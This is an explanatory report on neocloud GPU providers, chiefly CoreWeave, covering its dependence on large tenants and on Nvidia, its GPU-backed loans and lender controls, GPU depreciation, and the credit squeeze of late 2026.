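OpenAI probably used some of the capacity that Microsoft rented from CoreWeave, but the evidence is limited and there is no public figure for how much. CNBC reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had agreed to rent from CoreWeave, and an unnamed source said the purpose was to give OpenAI enough computing power. The report is plausible because Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. But CoreWeave's filings list Microsoft as the customer without identifying who uses the machines, and Microsoft also needs GPUs for its own products and its other cloud customers. The arrangement may have changed since OpenAI began renting from CoreWeave directly.

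The size of that hidden use could greatly change how concentrated the tenants appear. If Customer B is OpenAI, and OpenAI also uses everything that Microsoft rents as Customer A, then OpenAI would have been the end user behind 54 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Herfindahl index for end users would be at least 54² = 2,916, about twice the 1,476 for the two direct customers. Both assumptions may be wrong, and the second is extreme, but they are compatible with CoreWeave's figures.

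A chain also protects the neocloud from the lab's credit risk, which the hyperscaler bears until its contract with the neocloud comes up for renewal. If OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft, Microsoft would still owe CoreWeave under its take-or-pay contract. The loss of OpenAI's demand would affect CoreWeave only at renewal, perhaps years later.

### Do the largest tenants have power over the neoclouds?

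Large tenants influence what neoclouds build. CoreWeave says all its GPUs come from Nvidia because its customer contracts require Nvidia chips. It also told investors that customers may place "considerable pressure" on it to meet tight schedules. A neocloud that plans a data centre around one tenant's order has little choice but to accept that tenant's technical requirements.

Tenants have some protection if the neocloud fails to deliver. CoreWeave reduces its estimate of future revenue to allow for delays and for credits it may owe customers when service is unavailable. Microsoft's contract with Nebius goes further by letting Microsoft terminate an order if Nebius misses the delivery date and cannot provide alternative capacity. The customer affected by CoreWeave's late data centre in 2025 accepted a new schedule, but a tenant with a termination right could demand a lower price in return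 for waiting.

In March 2025 CoreWeave issued $350 million of shares to a strategic customer, almost certainly OpenAI. This was a different kind of concession, equivalent to a discount of about 3 per cent on a contract worth up to $11.9 billion, and it let the customer benefit from any rise in CoreWeave's value.

The largest tenants can build their own data centres, as Microsoft and Meta already do. They can't easily use this option to get out of an existing take-or-pay contract, but they can decline to renew it. CoreWeave acknowledges that customers might also redesign their systems to need less of its service. OpenAI and Anthropic have less capacity of their own, although they can make several cloud companies compete for their business.

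Tenants also gain influence by paying in advance. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits in the three months after its third-quarter results, roughly two and a half times its revenue for the quarter. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of its spending in 2027, according to Gulf News. Microsoft agreed to pay IREN about $1.9 billion in advance, a fifth of the value of their contract.

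Tenants' prepayments are especially valuable to a neocloud when borrowing is expensive. Yields on some of CoreWeave's debt rose above 15 per cent in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Hits 17-Month Low Before Reversing Losses* (2026). At that rate, receiving $1 billion one year early would save CoreWeave up to $150 million in interest, and a tenant could ask for part of the saving as a discount. But if the neocloud fails before it delivers the capacity, a tenant that paid in advance may have to try to recover its money alongside other creditors.

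CoreWeave raised its prices twice in the third quarter of 2026, by 25 and then 10 per cent, which is the best evidence that tenants do not dominate. Asianet Newsable reported that CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, linked the first increase, in July, to demand and said the company was also charging customers for higher component costs. *Csúcson a csipbérleti díjak* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, put margins on newly signed contracts 5 to 10 percentage points above those on earlier ones and attributed most of the difference to the premium that customers paid for Vera Rubin chips.

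Customers who needed capacity quickly paid far more. In September, CoreWeave (2026) announced contracts of three to six months at an annual rate of about $40 million per megawatt. Jim Chanos put CoreWeave's revenue per active megawatt at $9.2 million, less than a quarter of that rate. The two figures are not fully comparable, because CoreWeave divided only by the power that the rented clusters needed. CoreWeave did not say how much capacity it had sold at the higher rate.

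CoreWeave has an interest in advertising strong demand, but its actions fit its claims. In August, Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out", according to Fortune (2026). In November he said CoreWeave could sell all its capacity at once but was choosing to hold some back. A company under pressure from its tenants would be unlikely to leave capacity unsold. Existing customers accounted for about 90 per cent of the year-over-year growth in its third-quarter revenue, so tenants that already knew its service were renting more.

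The price increases probably affected some tenants more than others. Customer A's payments fell slightly between the second and third quarters of 2026, from about $927 million to $879 million. If the July increase of 25 per cent had applied to all of A's capacity, its bill would have risen to almost $1.2 billion, unless A had also cut its use sharply. More likely, A has long contracts with fixed prices. In that case, new customers and existing ones that wanted more capacity would have paid most of the increase.

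Bargaining power therefore depends heavily on when a tenant negotiates. A large tenant has the most influence before construction, when the neocloud needs the tenant's contract to raise money and can still change the design. After signing, the tenant is committed to paying and the neocloud usually can't raise the price. During a shortage, a tenant that needs more capacity has to accept the neocloud's terms, however large its existing contract is.

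Neoclouds may also be growing less dependent on tenants that can sign five-year contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan facility, its first designed to support shorter customer contracts. The loan makes it easier for CoreWeave to rent to smaller companies at current prices. But more contracts will come up for renewal within a few years, when tenants could demand lower prices if the shortage has ended.

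## How dependent are neoclouds on Nvidia?

Neoclouds depend on Nvidia for nearly all their GPUs, and many now depend on it for money as well. Nvidia owns shares in some neoclouds, rents capacity from them, guarantees part of their income and leases data centres that it may pass on to others. It has much more power over their growth than over chips it has already sold, because it decides who gets scarce new chips and whose borrowing it will support.

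### Supply

CoreWeave buys only Nvidia GPUs and has told investors that it has no long-term guarantee of supply. Its clusters also contain AMD and Intel processors, but CoreWeave does not use these in place of Nvidia's GPUs.

CoreWeave's largest supplier reportedly accounted for 57 per cent of its purchases in 2023, 46 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025. The fall does not mean that CoreWeave needed Nvidia less, because Nvidia often sells its chips through server makers, which a neocloud's accounts may list as the supplier. Goldman Sachs expected two server makers, Dell and Super Micro, to benefit from neocloud orders, according to NDTV Profit's *What Are AI Neoclouds*.

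Suppose a neocloud buys equally from four server makers, and Nvidia's parts make up 70 per cent of the cost of every server. Its largest supplier receives 25 per cent of its spending on servers, although 70 per cent of the money ends up with Nvidia. CoreWeave's figures may show only that it spread its orders over more server makers.

Nvidia has the most power over its customers when chips are scarce, because it has to choose which of them go short. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), Nvidia said that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in its next financial year, but that it could supply growth of only about 70 per cent. On those figures, customers as a group would get roughly 85 per cent of what they wanted (170 ÷ 200). Nvidia expected the shortage to last until at least January 2028.

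Nvidia has given some neoclouds early access to new products. CoreWeave was to be the first to get its Vera processors under a deal that included a $2 billion investment, Wccftech reported in January 2026. Nebius was to be the first to get another new system, the Groq 3 LPX. This early access seems at odds with Nvidia's description of itself as "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud". But it is also practical to send new equipment first to companies that can install it quickly, and neither case shows Nvidia withholding chips to punish a neocloud.

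Nvidia can also raise prices. It has announced increases for the quarter beginning in February 2027, after the cost of memory rose sharply. A neocloud that has promised a tenant a fixed price may have to absorb the increase on any chips it has yet to buy.

Nvidia needs neoclouds too. In the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, 44 per cent of its data-centre revenue ($47.5 billion of $107.6 billion) came from a category that combines AI clouds with industrial and enterprise customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The Decoder's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI startups to loosen Big Tech's grip* notes that supporting neoclouds makes Nvidia less reliant on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are designing their own chips.

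But Nvidia needs neoclouds as a group more than it needs most of them individually, and it could lose a small one with little effect. Nvidia expected neoclouds to have 8 GW of installed capacity by the end of 2026. CoreWeave, the largest, had about a fifth of that running in September.

### Shares, purchases and leases

The table lists Nvidia's main reported financial ties to neoclouds. The share deals and the CoreWeave purchase agreement come from Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, on the lease guarantees. The $20 billion figure for leases comes from Asianet Newsable's summary of a report in The Information.

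| Nvidia's role | Arrangement | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Shares in CoreWeave | $2 billion | January 2026 |
| Shareholder | Investment in Nebius | $2 billion | Announced March 2026 |
| Shareholder | Five-year option on IREN shares | Up to $2.1 billion | 2026 |
| Customer | CoreWeave's unsold capacity | $6.3 billion | Agreed 2025 |
| Guarantor | AI clouds' data-centre leases | Up to $3.5 billion | Reported August 2026 |
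| Lessee | Data-centre leases supporting neoclouds | $20 billion | Reported October 2026 |

Nvidia's shares give it little formal control over CoreWeave. The shares it bought in January 2026, at $87.20 each, were roughly 4.4 per cent of CoreWeave's shares at the end of that month, but carried only 1.5 per cent of the votes, because the founders' shares have extra votes. Nvidia already held some shares, but its total stake was still far too small to outvote the founders. The IREN option is more directly useful to Nvidia as a chip seller, because its terms depend partly on the deployment of chips.

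As a customer, Nvidia can pay for clusters that would otherwise sit unused. Its $6.3 billion agreement with CoreWeave covers capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to anyone else. Demand for CoreWeave's capacity was strong in 2026, so Nvidia has probably had little reason to use the agreement so far. Nvidia also reportedly agreed in 2025 to rent back GPUs it had sold to Lambda.

Nvidia does need computing capacity for its own research, including designing chips and developing AI models. Its multi-year agreements with cloud companies came to $26.0 billion in October 2025 and $29 billion in July 2026. These totals don't separate neoclouds from other cloud companies, or capacity Nvidia needed from capacity it rented mainly to help the company supplying it.

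Leasing data centres gives Nvidia influence over which neoclouds can expand. Kress said Nvidia had signed data-centre leases of about 15 years and expected to reassign them to third parties. Finished buildings are in short supply, so Nvidia could favour a neocloud by offering it a site. Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Much of that total is for Nvidia's own research, and it is unclear how the $20 billion of leases fits into it.

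Nvidia has used its financial support to keep rival chips out of one very large site. In August 2026, it agreed to support OpenAI's leases at a campus in Ohio that will house only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. OpenAI is a frontier lab rather than a neocloud, so the deal does not show that Nvidia has sought similar terms from neoclouds, though it could do so when it supports their leases.

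### The revenue guarantee

In July 2026, Nvidia introduced a financing model that combines revenue sharing with credit support, often called a backstop. Lenders usually want a neocloud to commit its whole data centre to one long-term tenant before they will finance it. Under Nvidia's model, Nvidia promises to pay for part of the capacity if the neocloud can't rent it out. In return, it takes a share of the rent above a set level.

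Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, describe guarantees that typically last six years. In their example, a neocloud rents out a GPU for $6.75 an hour in the first year and Nvidia guarantees $3.68. If Nvidia's share is 40 per cent, the split is:

$6.75 − $3.68 = $3.07 above the guarantee

$3.07 × 40% = $1.23 for Nvidia

$6.75 − $1.23 = $5.52 for the neocloud

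Nvidia would receive about 18 per cent of the rent on average over the six years. Nishball and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which has an interest in the success of these deals because it advises lenders on them. Their figures come from a model, and actual figures may differ because each neocloud negotiates its own terms.

The guarantee protects lenders better than it protects the neocloud's owners. If the neocloud had to rent all the capacity to Nvidia at the guaranteed prices, it could repay its debts, but its owners would earn nothing or lose a little. If it rented the capacity to short-term customers at the prices assumed in the model, the project would return 25.4 per cent a year, compared with 40.7 per cent without the guarantee. Only a neocloud that could have financed the cluster without Nvidia's help could earn the higher return.

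Nvidia can therefore influence which companies enter the market and whom they serve. The programme aims to make more capacity available to start-ups and other customers that want short contracts. Goldman Sachs named Firmus and Sharon AI, two smaller neoclouds, as early partners. Firmus plans to install 170,000 Nvidia chips at a campus in Indonesia, and Nvidia will earn money from selling the chips and from renting out the capacity it supports. Kress told investors that Nvidia would "get paid twice", and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* criticises the company for collecting revenue twice from the same chips.

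Nvidia's support has limits. Kress said in November that its guarantees take effect only if partners build and deliver the infrastructure, so a neocloud still bears the risk of a delayed site. Nvidia also reported that its commitments to neoclouds had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion in a quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Its total guarantees could cost up to $118 billion, but $105 billion of that is for the Ohio campus, which leaves at most $13 billion for other projects. Nvidia must therefore count most of the $32 billion separately from its guarantees.

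By 17 November 2026, Nvidia had not made a payment under any of its guarantees. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because many of the projects are unfinished and demand for GPUs was strong throughout 2026.

### How much neoclouds rely on Nvidia's credit

The Information's October report also said that Nvidia was helping neoclouds through easier credit terms. These could include letting them pay later for their chips. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that Nvidia's customers owed it $81 billion on 25 October 2026. This was about 64 days of revenue at that quarter's rate of sales, up from 53 days a year earlier.

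Most of that increase may be unrelated to neoclouds. Nvidia said in August that customers were taking longer to pay because it had extended terms for large purchases by certain companies with investment-grade credit ratings. CoreWeave and Nebius don't have such ratings, as Euronews (2026) notes. The figures don't show whether Nvidia has also eased terms for neoclouds.

Share prices in November give a rough indication of how much investors thought neoclouds relied on Nvidia. NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) reported that Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who had led many of its financing deals, resigned as chief executive on 12 November. CoreWeave's shares fell, while those of Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom rose, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia After Huang*. Five days later, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia would continue its support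 but be "disciplined and selective". Nebius and IREN rose by more than 10 per cent in overnight trading, and CoreWeave by 9 per cent.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. IREN's shares rose 24 per cent that day, CoreWeave's 22 per cent and Nebius's 20 per cent. Nvidia's own shares rose 32 per cent, so some of the gains probably reflected relief about the AI industry in general. AMD's and Broadcom's shares had risen after the resignation, which more strongly suggests that investors saw a problem for companies tied to Nvidia and not only for AI companies in general.

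### Circular financing

Critics worry that Nvidia is paying for some of its own sales. Investor Michael Burry and technology commentator Ed Zitron made this criticism of its support for OpenAI's Ohio campus, and linked it to Nvidia's wider ties with CoreWeave and others, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS Stocks Climb*. A simplified example shows how the money could move:

1. Nvidia buys $1 of new shares in a neocloud.
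2. The neocloud borrows another $3 and spends all $4 on equipment. This fits the loans of 70 to 80 per cent of a cluster's value that Nishball and colleagues describe.
3. If all the equipment comes from Nvidia, Nvidia records $4 of revenue. At its gross margin of about 75 per cent, $3 of this is gross profit.
4. Nvidia rents some of the capacity over the next few years, and the neocloud uses the rent to repay its lenders.

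Nvidia has recorded a $4 sale, but $1 of that was its own money, and its rent will help repay the $3 the neocloud borrowed. What the deal means for Nvidia depends on how much of the neocloud's rental income comes from Nvidia itself. If outside tenants rent the capacity instead, their money repays the lenders, and Nvidia has simply invested in a customer. If Nvidia is the only tenant, it has in effect bought its own chips on credit.

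Nvidia's circular financing of CoreWeave appears to be small. Its $2 billion investment equalled about 5 per cent of the property and equipment on CoreWeave's balance sheet in March 2026, and its $6.3 billion agreement to buy unsold capacity equals about 5 per cent of CoreWeave's September backlog. CoreWeave's lenders and other tenants are taking much larger risks than Nvidia.

The criticism is more serious for smaller neoclouds that could not build without a guarantee. Nvidia can record the sale of the chips as soon as it delivers them, but investors may not learn for years whether there are enough tenants. A large order from one of these neoclouds is therefore weaker evidence of demand than an order from a company that already has tenants.

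Kress anticipated the charge of circular financing in August while discussing Nvidia's support for frontier labs. She said that the labs had proven technology and rapidly growing demand, and that Nvidia could send the chips to other customers if necessary. She argued that independent lenders assess every neocloud deal on its merits and that Nvidia makes no loans itself. She also said that customers were fully using Nvidia's chips at every cloud company it supplied.

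Heavy use of existing chips is good evidence that outside demand is real, and CoreWeave's ability to raise prices supports this. The argument about independent lenders is less convincing. Nishball and colleagues say that lenders accept these deals because Nvidia has a very high credit rating, so their willingness to lend may reflect trust in Nvidia more than confidence in the neocloud. If one neocloud failed, its chips could go to other customers, but in a general downturn those customers would probably want fewer chips too.

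### Exceptions

Neoclouds can use other chips. Crusoe has ordered AMD GPUs, and Google has placed its own chips in data centres run by other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are also developing their own chips, as an analyst pointed out to Nvidia in August. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that both would keep using Nvidia's systems, partly because they would need to run their services in data centres around the world that they had not built.

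Tenants strongly influence whether a neocloud depends on Nvidia. CoreWeave buys Nvidia GPUs because its tenants ask for them, and a large tenant could specify another chip in its next contract. The neocloud would then need staff who could run the new system and lenders who would finance it. Smaller tenants may find it harder to switch if they have written their software for Nvidia's chips.

If a lab supplied its own chips, a neocloud could replace some of its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on the lab. The neocloud would operate the cluster without owning the chips, which are its most valuable equipment, and it might struggle to find another tenant for chips designed around one company's models. Nvidia's GPUs are easier to rent to someone else, which is one reason neoclouds may keep preferring them even when alternatives are available.

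### After the chips are sold

Nvidia's roles give it some information about a cluster after a sale. It knows what equipment it shipped, although a server maker may know more about where the equipment went. It can learn how a cluster performs through its benchmarking programme, in which CoreWeave takes part. To calculate its share of a neocloud's revenue, it must also receive some record of the rent earned on the capacity it supports. None of this requires Nvidia to know which model a tenant is training or what the model can do.

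Nvidia has said that its GPUs contain no "kill switch" to turn them off remotely. If it refused to sell a neocloud more chips, the existing clusters would keep running, but the neocloud might be unable to fulfil contracts for future capacity. Withholding technical support would have a more gradual effect, as faults became harder to repair. If Nvidia stopped providing software updates, tenants could probably keep using their existing software for a while, but might miss security fixes and improvements that new models need.

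Nvidia could hurt a neocloud much sooner by refusing credit, especially one with half-finished data centres that needed to borrow. Nvidia can decline to offer new guarantees or invest more, but it can't withdraw from guarantees it has already signed. It would also share the losses if a neocloud failed, since it may own shares in the company, expect part of its revenue and be waiting for payment for its chips.

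## How does GPU-backed debt work, and what do lenders control?

A GPU-backed loan is a loan to a subsidiary whose main assets are AI chips and a tenant's promise to pay to use them. Most of CoreWeave's GPU-backed loans are delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), which it draws in stages as it installs equipment and then repays on a schedule. The lenders have extensive power over the subsidiary's cash, assets and further borrowing, which they use to protect repayment. They have little reason to ask what a tenant does with the chips.

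### From a signed contract to a repaid loan

The tenant first signs a contract with CoreWeave, which then transfers it to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), as CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan shows. The SPV in that deal took over contracts with two tenants when the loan closed in May. It also acquires the GPUs and other equipment needed to fulfill the contracts. CoreWeave redacted the tenants' names in the public copy but elsewhere described them as large customers without investment-grade credit ratings.

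Lenders release the money in stages, as the SPV requests it to buy and install equipment, and the loan covers only part of the purchase price. CoreWeave says the amount available under the $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 also depends on whether projected income covers the debt and on conditions at each site. The May agreement includes standard forms for the SPV's reports on construction, installation and operations.

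Once the cluster is running, the tenant's payments go into an account that the lenders control. In loans of this kind, the bank holding the account usually pays running costs and fees first, then interest and principal, and then tops up the reserves if needed. CoreWeave receives what is left. The reserve for the $8.5 billion loan covers roughly three months of debt payments and operating expenses, so the SPV could keep paying its bills for about that long if its tenant stopped paying.

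The lenders can also stop the surplus from reaching CoreWeave. Under the May agreement, this "cash trap" applies when a breach of a tenant's contract gives the SPV or the tenant the right to terminate it. The money then builds up in a separate account, where it protects the lenders.

### Guarantees, covenants and consents

The lenders have first claim on nearly everything the SPV owns, including the chips, the tenant contracts, the bank accounts and any data-centre leases it has taken over. They also have a claim on the shares in the SPV, which would let them take over the whole company instead of seizing its assets one by one.

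CoreWeave has guaranteed most of its DDTLs, so the lenders can claim against CoreWeave if the SPV cannot pay. CoreWeave's bondholders do not have the same access to the SPV, because the SPV's lenders are paid first. Keeping the SPV separate therefore protects its lenders much more than it protects CoreWeave. The $8.5 billion loan is an exception, since its lenders can claim against CoreWeave only in limited circumstances.

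Covenants are promises that restrict the borrower for the life of the loan. CoreWeave's SPVs face limits on borrowing more, paying dividends, selling assets, merging and doing business with other parts of the group. The $8.5 billion loan also requires the SPV to protect itself against changes in interest rates and power costs. A $2.6 billion loan from August 2026 requires the SPV's income to be at least 1.35 times its debt payments once the drawing period ends, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

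If the SPV defaults, the lenders can demand immediate repayment. They often have reason to renegotiate instead, because a cluster still earning rent is worth more to them than a dispute. CoreWeave's *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2026), signed in February 2025, required the agreement of "Consenting Lenders". All the lenders joined its *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2025) that December. BamSEC, a database of company filings, also lists a "limited waiver", in which lenders excused CoreWeave from some term of a loan. CoreWeave's founders control its shareholder votes, but they need lenders' consent to change these agreements.

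### An illustrative cluster

In a hypothetical example, a neocloud builds a cluster for $1 billion and borrows $850 million of it for five years, somewhat more than the 70 to 80 per cent that lenders usually provide. The tenant pays $400 million a year, and the cluster costs $120 million a year to run, which leaves $280 million a year to pay the lenders.

With equal annual payments, the debt service (interest plus principal) is:

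annual payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−5)

Debt-service cover is the $280 million divided by this payment. If cover falls below 1, the cluster earns too little to pay its lenders.

| | 6% interest | 11% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Annual debt service | $202 million | $230 million |
| Cover if the tenant pays in full | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Cover if the tenant pays 25% less | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Fall in rent that brings cover down to 1 | About 20% | About 12% |
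| Largest loan with cover of 1.35 | $874 million | $767 million |

If rent falls by a quarter, the money available to lenders falls by more than a third, from $280 million to $180 million, because the running costs stay the same. The interest rate matters less than the rent in this example, but it determines how much the neocloud can borrow. With a minimum cover of 1.35, lenders would approve the $850 million loan at 6 per cent interest. At 11 per cent, they would lend about $83 million less, and the neocloud would have to find that money elsewhere before it could build.

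### CoreWeave's loans from 2023 to 2026

CoreWeave's GPU-backed loans have become cheaper since 2023, though the price varies greatly with the tenant. Most have a floating rate, set as a margin above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. The table uses the effective rates CoreWeave reported for the end of 2025.

| Loan | Date | Size | Known tenants | Interest | Rating | Leading lenders or arrangers |
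|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | $2.3 billion | Not stated | 15% effective | Not stated | Blackstone, Magnetar |
| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024 | $7.6 billion | Not stated | 10% effective | Partly investment grade | Blackstone, Magnetar |
| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | $2.6 billion | OpenAI | SOFR + 4.00 points | Not stated | Morgan Stanley, MUFG |
| DDTL 2.1 | September 2025 | $3.0 billion | Not stated | SOFR + 4.25 points | Not stated | Not stated |
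| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | A3 / A (low) | MUFG, Morgan Stanley, Blackstone |
| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two without investment-grade ratings | SOFR + 4.50 points | Ba2 / BB+ | Morgan Stanley, MUFG |
| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6 billion | A mix of AI, finance and technology companies | SOFR + 5.50 points | Ba2 / BB+ | JPMorgan, MUFG |

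Investment firms led the first two loans, but commercial banks took over much of this lending as it became more familiar. At least ten banks took part in the July 2025 loan for OpenAI's contract, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*. The May 2026 loan was the first of its kind that arrangers sold widely to investors.

Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, called CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan the first investment-grade financing secured by GPU equipment and a customer contract. This probably means the first to be investment grade in full, because CoreWeave says parts of its 2024 loan were also investment grade. Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion supported the new loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The lenders had therefore committed less than half of what Meta had promised to pay.

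A comparison with the May loan suggests that lenders trusted Meta much more than they trusted CoreWeave. CoreWeave guaranteed the May loan in full, yet its margin was twice the margin on the $8.5 billion loan, which had only a limited guarantee. The difference of 2.25 percentage points costs $22.5 million a year on every $1 billion of debt.

The August loan lasts about five years, but the tenants' contracts average only about three, according to CoreWeave (2026). The lenders therefore also bear the risk that CoreWeave will neither renew those contracts nor find new tenants. In the illustrative example, the neocloud would still owe between $370 million and $394 million after three years, depending on the interest rate.

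### Bonds, suppliers and customers

CoreWeave uses other borrowing to pay for what the GPU-backed loans don't cover. Its senior bonds are debts of the parent company, and their holders have no claim on particular chips. CoreWeave sold two issues of these bonds in 2025, at fixed rates of 9.25 and 9 per cent. It raised more than $10 billion from unsecured and convertible bonds in the second quarter of 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026).

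Convertible bonds pay less interest because investors can exchange them for shares if the price rises enough. CoreWeave paid only 1.75 per cent on the $2.6 billion of convertibles it sold in December 2025, but the exchange price was about $107.80 a share. In late 2026 the shares traded at less than half that. If they stay below the exchange price until the bonds mature in 2031, CoreWeave will have to repay debt that it may have hoped to turn into shares.

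Equipment makers also lend to CoreWeave, usually for one to three years, and keep a claim on the equipment until the company repays them. CoreWeave owed them $4.7 billion at the end of March 2026. These loans help it get equipment quickly, but it must repay them much sooner than a five-year DDTL.

Customer prepayments carry no ordinary interest, but CoreWeave owes the customer a service in return. At the end of 2025, it had received $8.2 billion for services it had yet to provide, twice as much as a year earlier. A prepayment can also become debt. The venture business of Magnetar, an investment firm, paid CoreWeave a $230 million deposit for computing that its portfolio companies might use. After they agreed in February 2025 that either side could end the deal, CoreWeave began to count the deposit as debt, because it would have to repay any unused money plus a return equivalent to 12 per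 cent a year.

Prepayments can also weaken a later loan. Suppose the tenant in the illustrative example pays a fifth of its five-year contract, or $400 million, in advance. The neocloud then needs to borrow only $600 million, and cover at 6 per cent is 1.40, almost the same as before. But if it borrows $850 million anyway and spends the prepayment on another project, cover falls to 0.99, because the tenant has already paid part of each year's rent. Careful lenders would therefore lend less.

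Other neoclouds have used similar methods on a smaller scale. Lambda borrowed $500 million against its GPUs in 2024, in a deal led by the Australian bank Macquarie. Crusoe obtained a $225 million credit facility from the investment firm Upper90 and a $750 million one from Brookfield in 2025. Nebius has relied more on convertible bonds, although it said it would also borrow against its Microsoft contract.

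### How long do GPUs keep their value?

CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts. Its depreciation of $2.4 billion in 2025 fits this policy, since it owned about $15 billion of technology equipment on average that year. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue that technology companies spread these costs over too many years, because Nvidia releases better chips every two or three years.

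The depreciation period a company chooses has a large effect on its reported profit. The $1 billion cluster in the example has $280 million a year left after running costs. Over six years, depreciation is $167 million a year, which leaves a profit of $113 million before interest. Over four years, depreciation rises to $250 million a year and the profit falls to $30 million. Over three years, depreciation is $333 million a year and the cluster makes a loss of $53 million. If CoreWeave had used four years instead of six in 2025, its depreciation would have been roughly $1.2 billion higher and its net loss about twice as large.

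None of this changes how much cash the tenant pays. A lender cares more about whether the chips can earn enough rent until the neocloud has repaid the loan. Most of CoreWeave's DDTLs last about five years, so their lenders don't need the chips to earn anything in the sixth year. But book value gives a rough idea of how well the chips protect a lender. After three years, the example cluster would have a book value of $500 million under the six-year policy, comfortably above the remaining debt, but only $250 million under a four-year policy, well below it.

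The reported rise of 30 to 50 per cent in rents for CoreWeave's Ampere and Hopper chips supports the company's position. Nvidia introduced Ampere in 2020, so CoreWeave was still earning rent on some chips of that generation about six years after its launch. This is better evidence than a forecast, but it comes from a company that benefits from high valuations, and a percentage increase does not show how far rents had fallen beforehand.

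The shortage of new chips probably explains much of the rise. Tenants that can easily get the newest, far faster systems will rent old ones only at a much lower price. Nvidia expected the shortage to last until at least January 2028, but the August 2026 loan runs until about 2031, so the loan's lenders could face several years of lower rents.

### The credit squeeze of October to December 2026

CoreWeave's debt grew from $21.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $46.8 billion on 30 September 2026. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that $41.6 billion of this gave lenders a claim on the parent company and $5.2 billion did not. Net interest rose from $536 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $846 million in the third, and CoreWeave expected $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth.

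The debt is heavy even compared with CoreWeave's cash earnings. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $2.26 billion in the third quarter, or 2.7 times its interest payments. But CoreWeave also has to repay principal, and in March it had about $6.1 billion due by the end of the year, or roughly $2 billion a quarter. On these figures, its earnings covered only about 79 per cent of interest and principal together. The estimate leaves out customer prepayments, which bring in more cash, and any repayments on debt CoreWeave took on after March.

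Investors began selling its bonds in October. The table shows bond prices per dollar of face value and the cost of five-year credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default. A cost of 100 basis points equals 1 per cent of the insured debt per year.

| Date in 2026 | Bonds | Default insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 October | 2032 bonds fell to 75 cents; yields reached 15% | 1,130 basis points |
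| 5–6 November | Yield on 2032 bonds rose above 16% | Above 1,289, then about 1,155 |
| 12 November | 2031 bonds recovered to 82.25 cents | Fell after results |
| 1 December | 2031 bonds at 78.98 cents, yielding 16.2% | About 1,167 |
| 4 December | Yield on 2031 bonds briefly neared 18% | Not stated |

UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* gives the early November figures, and Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load* gives those for 12 November. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, from the German investment site Aktiencheck, gives the 1 December figures but relies on a single source for them.

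CoreWeave pays fixed interest on the bonds it has already sold, so these yields do not increase its payments on them. A 2031 bond with a face value of $1,000 still pays $97.50 a year. An investor who buys it for $790 earns about 12 per cent a year from that interest, and a further gain if CoreWeave repays the full $1,000 in 2031. But investors would demand a similar yield on any new debt CoreWeave sells.

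The price of default insurance in mid-October implied a 60 per cent chance that CoreWeave would default, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Such estimates depend on how much investors expect to recover after a default. A common approximation is:

chance of default = 1 − e^(−annual cost × years ÷ share lost in a default)

Insurance against default that costs 11.3 per cent a year for five years implies a 61 per cent chance of default over that period if investors would lose 60 per cent of their money, and 51 per cent if they would lose 80 per cent. The true risk was probably lower, because sellers of insurance want to be paid for uncertainty as well as expected losses. In November, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28 per cent, but a company can default without going bankrupt.

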